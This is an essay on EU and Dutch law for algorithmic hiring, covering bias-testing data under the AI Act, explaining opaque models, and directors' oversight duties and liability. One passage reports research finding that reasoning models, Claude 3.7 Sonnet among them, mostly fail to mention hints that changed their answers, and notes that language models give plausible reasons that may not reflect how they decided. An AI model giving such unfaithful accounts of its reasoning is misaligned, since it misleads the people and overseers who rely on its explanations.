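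Collecting data on ethnicity is itself a risk. Moerel acknowledges the Dutch fear that politicians could abuse ethnic records on crime, but thinks the benefits outweigh that risk. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) are more cautious in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*. They warn that collection can reinforce oppression, and consider giving the people concerned a say in governing the data. It is reasonable to expect this of an employer that asks applicants for their ethnicity, since the applicants could be harmed if the data leaks or is used for another purpose.

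The law has moved part of the way towards Moerel's position. In 2018 she wrote that EU law did not allow the use of special-category data for recruitment. The AI Act later introduced an exception for checking bias, first in Article 10(5) for providers of high-risk systems, and since 2026 in Article 4a, which also covers deployers and other AI systems. In the preamble to the change, the EU calls finding and correcting bias a substantial public interest, which is one of the GDPR's grounds for using special-category data. Companies can already use the exception, before the main high-risk duties start, but they must record why no other data would do.

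Moerel had wanted something broader. She thinks the law should ask whether a use of data is sensitive, and regards preventing discrimination as a non-sensitive use if the company ensures that the data serve no other purpose. The AI Act keeps the categories and makes an exception for one use. The exception also fits some of her methods better than others:

- Gender is not special-category data under the GDPR, so an employer doesn't need the exception to repair test scores by gender. It does need it, or another ground, for ethnicity.
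- The duty to delete the data afterwards suits a periodic check but not LinkedIn's method, because sorting every new candidate by ethnic background, as LinkedIn planned to do, requires the data permanently.
- Because the data may not go to other parties, an employer that discovers a bias may be unable to pass the evidence to the vendor that has to fix it, unless summary figures are enough.

According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that such processing remain limited to what is strictly necessary, with a clear scope and robust safeguards. The final text keeps the strict necessity test, but *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, still lists special-category data among the areas where the change weakens or complicates protection.

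### Can a company justify a black box?

Moerel and Storm argue that a company can tell people its criteria only if it knows them, so to that extent the algorithm must not be a black box. This is difficult with deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Loredan explains why in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, a dissertation written after the 2025 judgment. Training makes many small adjustments to a huge number of parameters, and what the network learns is spread across them. Tracing one decision back through the network is therefore impractical, and the learned patterns may not match any concept that people use.

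A company can still explain some decisions of such a system. In Moerel and Storm's article, a bank rejects a loan applicant who earns €50,000 but would have accepted the same person at €60,000. Telling the applicant this is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the result to change. The bank can find it by running the application again with higher incomes until the system approves the loan, without looking inside the model. The example therefore shows that the bank can explain the decision with little knowledge of its rules, although the article presents it as proof that the bank must know them. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since accepted that a counterfactual can be sufficient.

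The counterfactual is much weaker as a justification. Suppose the bank reruns the application with the income still at €50,000, changes only the neighbourhood, and the system approves it. Both explanations are true, and a bank that mentions only the income has hidden the one that matters. To justify the decision, the bank has to look for results that would count against it.

An employer can test an opaque hiring system in similar ways. It can check whether high scorers do better in the job, compare rejection rates between groups, and submit pairs of CVs that differ only in a name or address. Good results support using the system, and bad ones are reason enough to withdraw it. But the employer never sees how the people it rejected would have performed, and it can test only for the problems it thinks of. A rejected applicant can also fairly object that a system may work well on average and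 still have used an indefensible criterion in her case.

Language models add another difficulty, because they can produce a fluent reason for any rejection, and that reason may not reflect how the model reached its result. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints to the answer in test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's response. In those cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. The Court requires an account of the principles the company "actually applied", so an employer can't simply forward the model's own explanation to an applicant.

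The requirement to know the rules is thus too strict if it means understanding every step inside a model. The company must still know which data the system uses, what it selects for, how its results differ between groups, and which changes to an application alter the outcome. An employer could also limit the problem by using a language model only to extract facts from a CV, such as qualifications and years of experience, and then applying a simple points system. A recruiter can check the facts against the CV, and the employer can explain and defend how it awards points. The employer may have to accept less accurate predictions because, as Loredan notes, deep learning outperforms simpler methods in many commercial uses.

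## What directors must know and oversee

If a company chooses a less accurate hiring system because it can explain that system, it is making a business decision, and someone must be accountable for it. The management board runs the company's use of algorithms, and the supervisory board oversees that use. Members of both boards need to know enough about algorithms to do their jobs.

In the company that screens job applicants, the management board makes someone responsible for testing the software and acts on the results. The supervisory board asks how the management board knows that the software is fair, and judges whether the answer is good enough. Neither board has to inspect the model. But a supervisory director who doesn't know that software can discriminate without data on applicants' ethnicity will probably accept "we don't use that data" as an answer.

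### Moerel's work on cybersecurity

Moerel comes closest to these duties in her work on cybersecurity. According to Project Theseus's online profile *Lokke Moerel*, she chaired the commission of the Dutch Cyber Security Council that drafted guidance on companies' duty of care, including their liability for negligent patching (installing updates that close known security holes). The commission also drafted a white paper on harmonising such duties, which was the basis for discussions at a European conference in 2016. Both texts are the council's, and they cover the duties of companies rather than those of individual directors.

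A duty of care requires reasonable precautions, not perfect security. A company may have done nothing wrong if intruders exploit a flaw nobody knew about, but leaving an available update uninstalled for months is hard to defend. The same reasoning could apply to algorithms, though this extends Moerel's work and is not her own claim. Bias in hiring software is a known risk that employers can test for, so an employer that never tests for it resembles a company that never installs updates. The comparison is imperfect because an update fixes a specific fault, while a bias test may lead to a dispute over whether a difference between groups is justified.

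In Ethisphere's podcast *Why Cybersecurity is Critical to ESG Performance*, Moerel connects cybersecurity with environmental, social and governance policy. Her views on how much an individual director should know are harder to find, but she does have supervisory experience. SIDN, which manages the .nl internet domain, recruited her to its supervisory board to replace the member who had provided its legal expertise.

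### What the Code requires

*The Dutch Corporate Governance Code* (Corporate Governance Code Monitoring Committee, 2025) makes the management board responsible for "sustainable long-term value creation". According to the explanatory notes, this requires awareness of new technologies and their risks, including cybersecurity, data protection and "the ethical application of new technologies (e.g. 'Responsible AI')".

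Several provisions turn this into tasks. The management board should consider "the impact of new technologies and changing business models" when developing the strategy. It should identify the company's risks, decide how much risk to accept, and assess at least once a year whether its controls work. The supervisory board should regularly discuss the strategy and its main risks, and oversee the controls. Internal auditors should have direct access to the supervisory board's audit committee, so they can warn it about the hiring software without going through the executive who bought it.

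The Code does not define responsible AI, which appears only as an example in the notes. The rules on expertise are just as open-ended. As Cremers and colleagues summarise them, each director should have the specific expertise their duties require, and each supervisory director should be able to assess the broad outline of the company's management. The law requires at least one member of the audit committee to have expertise in accounts, but it does not generally require anyone on either board to understand a bias test.

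The AI Act doesn't fill this gap. Its literacy duty concerns staff and others who operate or use AI systems on a company's behalf. A recruiter who works with the scores clearly falls under it, but a supervisory director who never uses the software probably does not. The company could still sensibly include its directors in the training, with less on operating the tool and more on what questions to ask.

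### From a technology seat to a risk statement

During the 2016 revision, the committee proposed that every supervisory board have at least one member who understood new business models. According to INSEAD's *Supervising Digital Transformation*, a 2022 round table, the consultation showed that people considered this the whole board's responsibility, and the committee dropped the idea. It kept only a passage in the notes about being aware of new technologies.

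Moerel was not yet a member. A decree in the Staatscourant (2018), the Dutch government gazette, appointed her for four years from 1 January 2019, so she took part in the 2022 revision. That revision added new technologies to the subjects a strategy must cover, and cybersecurity, data protection and Responsible AI to the notes. These are her subjects, but the text does not show who proposed each change. All seven members revised it together, at the request of organisations representing companies, investors and employees.

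The next committee took office only on 17 March 2025. Its chair, Rob van Wingerden, told Management Scope that he had looked for new members but kept Moerel for continuity (*We want the code to become a source of inspiration again*). Three days after taking office, the committee published a Code with a new risk management statement. A working group of the Code's supporting organisations and the accountants' institute had agreed on that statement in 2023 (De Brauw, 2025), so the statement is even weaker evidence of Moerel's own views.

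The statement has been part of the management report since the 2025 financial year, according to De Brauw's *New Monitoring Committee adds risk management statement to Corporate Governance Code* (2025). In it, the management board must say how much certainty its controls give that it manages operational and compliance risks effectively, and explain why. Breaking discrimination law by using hiring software is a compliance risk. But the board chooses the level of certainty itself, may declare that it cannot manage a particular risk effectively, and need not mention the hiring software if that isn't one of the company's main risks. The statement is useful mainly because a board that has to give reasons must first find out which controls exist.

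### What companies reported about 2024

In December 2025 the committee published the first study of compliance with the 2022 Code, *Rapport monitoring boekjaar 2024* (Monitoring Commissie Corporate Governance Code, 2025). The research firm SEO checked the public reports of 136 companies against the Code's reporting provisions and found average compliance of 79%. Compliance was 94% for companies in the AEX, the index of the largest companies on the Amsterdam exchange, and 68% for Dutch companies listed abroad. Among all companies listed in the Netherlands it was 86%, nine percentage points lower than for 2019. SEO attributes the fall mainly to the stricter reporting rules of 2022.

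These figures measure disclosure. SEO left out the conduct provisions because a company counts as complying with them unless it declares otherwise, which companies rarely do. The duties to consider new technologies and manage their risks are conduct provisions, so a company could score 100% even if its board had never discussed an algorithm.

To learn more about conduct, SEO also surveyed the organisations, and 46% responded. About three quarters of the responding companies considered new technologies and business models in their strategy, and 15% referred explicitly to AI, data-driven solutions and digitalisation. Under the Code, all of them should consider new technologies, so about a quarter apparently fell short. The share among all the organisations may be higher, because companies that pay little attention to the Code are probably less likely to answer a survey about it.

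SEO also read the profiles in which supervisory boards describe the expertise they want:

| Expertise | Share of profiles that mention it |
|---|---|
| Accounting | 96% |
| Knowledge of the sector | 84% |
| Strategy or risk management | 81% |
| Corporate governance | 78% |
| Technology | 67% |
| Cybersecurity | 32% |
| AI | 16% (15% in the summary) |

Some companies replied that they regard AI as ordinary information technology and cybersecurity as part of risk management. Others thought these subjects mattered less in their business. The first answer is reasonable up to a point, since a board can value such knowledge without naming it, but boards name accounting separately from "general management". The committee concluded that companies consider new technologies and cyber risks in their strategy but make limited use of such knowledge when they select directors. It called this an important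 challenge.

### Who on the board knows about technology

*Technology Expertise in the Dutch Boardroom* (Keijzer and Lafarre, 2025) examines the biographies of 255 board members at 18 large Dutch listed companies in 2022 and 2025. The first method, a dictionary approach, searches them for listed terms that signal digital expertise. The second, topic modelling, needs no such list. It uses software to find groups of words that tend to occur together and to estimate how much of each biography belongs to each group.

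Some companies had appointed directors with a background in technology or set up technology committees. Four of the 18 boards had no identifiable digital expertise.

Biographies can overstate or understate a director's expertise. A former banker may mention a "digital transformation" that others carried out, while an engineer may leave out early technical work. Neither method can show whether a director would notice a weak answer about bias. The companies are also large, so the results may not hold for smaller ones. *Board's Digital Oversight and Expertise* (2024), an earlier chapter that used similar techniques, found some digital savviness on a majority of Dutch boards, consistent with 14 out of 18. Neither result shows whether boards with more expertise oversee algorithms better.

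Oehmichen, Weck and van Ees (2023), in *Directors' digital expertise and board diversity*, found that digital directors had served for less time on Dutch boards than their colleagues but differed little in age, gender or nationality. A newer director may find it harder to challenge an established chief executive, though length of service is only a rough guide to influence.

### One expert or a competent board?

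Participants in the INSEAD round table disagreed about how to bring in this knowledge. Ron van Kemenade, chief technology officer of the bank ING, warned that a specialist could become isolated because nobody else on the board would understand them. But he didn't think curiosity was enough either, saying he could think up clever questions about space travel without being a good supervisor of NASA. Corinne Vigreux, co-founder of the navigation company TomTom, would hire AI expertise from outside. Annet Aris, who sat on several supervisory boards, preferred someone who had already been through a digital transformation and made the mistakes.

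An expert on the board makes it harder for managers to get away with an empty answer, but the other directors may stop asking questions. In the hiring example, the most important questions aren't very technical, and every director can learn to ask them: whom does the software reject, who has checked, and what did the company change afterwards? An outside specialist can examine the model, but the board still has to decide whether the result is acceptable.

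For companies that use algorithms but don't develop them, basic knowledge across the whole board therefore seems more important than a reserved seat. A company can have both, just as an audit committee can have an accounting expert without excusing the other directors from understanding the accounts.

### When a director is personally liable

A director who neglects these duties is not automatically liable. The notes to the Code distinguish responsibility from liability, which requires that the director "can be seriously blamed". This test comes from Article 2:9 of the Dutch Civil Code, under which directors must perform their duties to the company properly. If the board mismanages the company, each member is in principle liable for the whole loss. A director escapes liability if they cannot be seriously blamed, taking into account the division of tasks, and were not negligent in trying to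 avert the consequences. Courts apply the same standard to supervisory directors, but judge them on their task of overseeing.

The Dutch Supreme Court explained the test for directors' liability in *Staleman v Van de Ven* in 1997. A court considers all the circumstances, including the company's activities and their usual risks, the division of tasks, any guidelines for the board, and the information a director had or should have had. It compares the director with one who is competent and conscientious. A director isn't liable for an ordinary mistake, but can't avoid liability simply by pleading ignorance.

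Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, as many large American companies are, have a duty of oversight that the state's courts developed from the 1996 *Caremark* case. They are liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring and reporting, or if they consciously ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board appeared to have no system for monitoring food safety. In 2022, a lower court dismissed a claim against directors of the software company SolarWinds over a cyberattack because the shareholders had not adequately alleged bad faith.

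Delaware thus requires bad faith, whereas grave carelessness can be enough in the Netherlands. But Dutch shareholders, unlike those in Delaware, cannot sue on the company's behalf. A Dutch claim under Article 2:9 belongs to the company, so usually only a new board or a bankruptcy trustee brings one.

### The board that never asked about bias

Suppose the screening software has rejected women at twice the rate of equally qualified men for three years. The company pays fines and compensation, and a new management board sues its predecessors, who never asked about bias. The outcome would depend on what else they did:

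- **They had put a competent team in charge of testing, and it reported no problems.** A serious reproach is unlikely even if the team was wrong, because directors may normally rely on capable staff.
- **Internal auditors had reported the difference, and the board did nothing.** A serious reproach is likely. The directors could also be liable in Delaware, because they ignored a warning.
- **Nobody tested the software, and nobody warned the board.** This is the hardest case. The directors can point out that hiring was the personnel manager's job and that nothing seemed wrong. The company can reply that bias in hiring software is a well-known risk, and that they should have had the information.

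In the third case, a court might well find the directors careless but see no serious reproach, especially if the software was one of many tools and the company hired few people with it. The directors' position will be weaker after December 2027, when the AI Act's main duties for such software begin to apply. It would be weaker still at a staffing agency, because selecting people is its core business. Delaware's courts have also been most willing to let claims proceed over risks that are central to a company.

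Supervisory directors who received reassuring reports would be in a better position than those who received none and never asked for any. Rejected applicants would normally claim against the company. To hold a director personally liable, they would have to show that the director acted unlawfully towards them and deserves serious personal reproach. The threat of liability may make directors more careful, but it gives applicants little direct protection.

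These are predictions. Petrin (2026) notes in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* that courts have given hardly any specific guidance on directors' duties concerning AI.

### A soft code or binding duties?

Van Wingerden wants directors to use the Code as a source of inspiration. He told Management Scope that "missing a box somewhere should not be actionable", and admitted that he never read the whole Code when he was a chief executive. His admission supports both sides of the argument, because more provisions might only create more work for the compliance department, but chief executives are unlikely to draw inspiration from a code they don't read.

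Courts can still take the Code into account. In a 2007 ruling on the bank ABN AMRO, the Dutch Supreme Court treated an earlier version as expressing the prevailing legal view in the Netherlands. A judge could therefore use the passage on Responsible AI when deciding what a competent director should have considered.

The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers sectors such as energy, transport and health, requires member states to make management bodies approve and oversee cybersecurity measures and take training, and to ensure they can be held liable for infringements. The AI Act has no similar training duty for directors. Keijzer and Lafarre think their findings justify considering a more structured approach to board expertise.

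The compliance study gives this some support, since a quarter of the surveyed companies apparently ignored a norm on technology that they could have met by discussing the subject. Training could become a formality too, because attendance is much easier to prove than understanding. A lighter option would be to require supervisory boards to report each year whether they had discussed the algorithms that decide about people, and what they had asked. Researchers could check this, and companies could still explain why they had not complied. But SEO found that supervisory boards' reports mostly describe procedure, so the committee would have to insist on substance.

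### Does AI change directors' duties?

Petrin argues that it does not yet, because existing duties are flexible enough. He expects rulings against companies to show what directors must pay attention to. If courts hold employers liable for failing to test hiring software, for example, a board that never asks about testing will be harder to defend. He writes mainly about American, Canadian and British law, but the argument also fits the Dutch test, which depends on known risks and what a competent director would do.

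Petrin thinks AI may eventually push the law towards holding the company as a whole accountable, with managers' personal fault playing a marginal role. Rules that depend on finding a human mistake work poorly when a system causes harm that nobody could foresee. Hiring software is a weak example of this problem, because somebody chose the software, decided whether to test it and let it reject people. Petrin himself expects that most harm will be traceable to failures of this kind. If the law did change this way, Moerel's argument would still largely hold, because the company already has the duty to justify an algorithm's decisions. Individual directors would have less reason to fear a claim, so more would depend on whether regulators and supervisory boards ask the questions.
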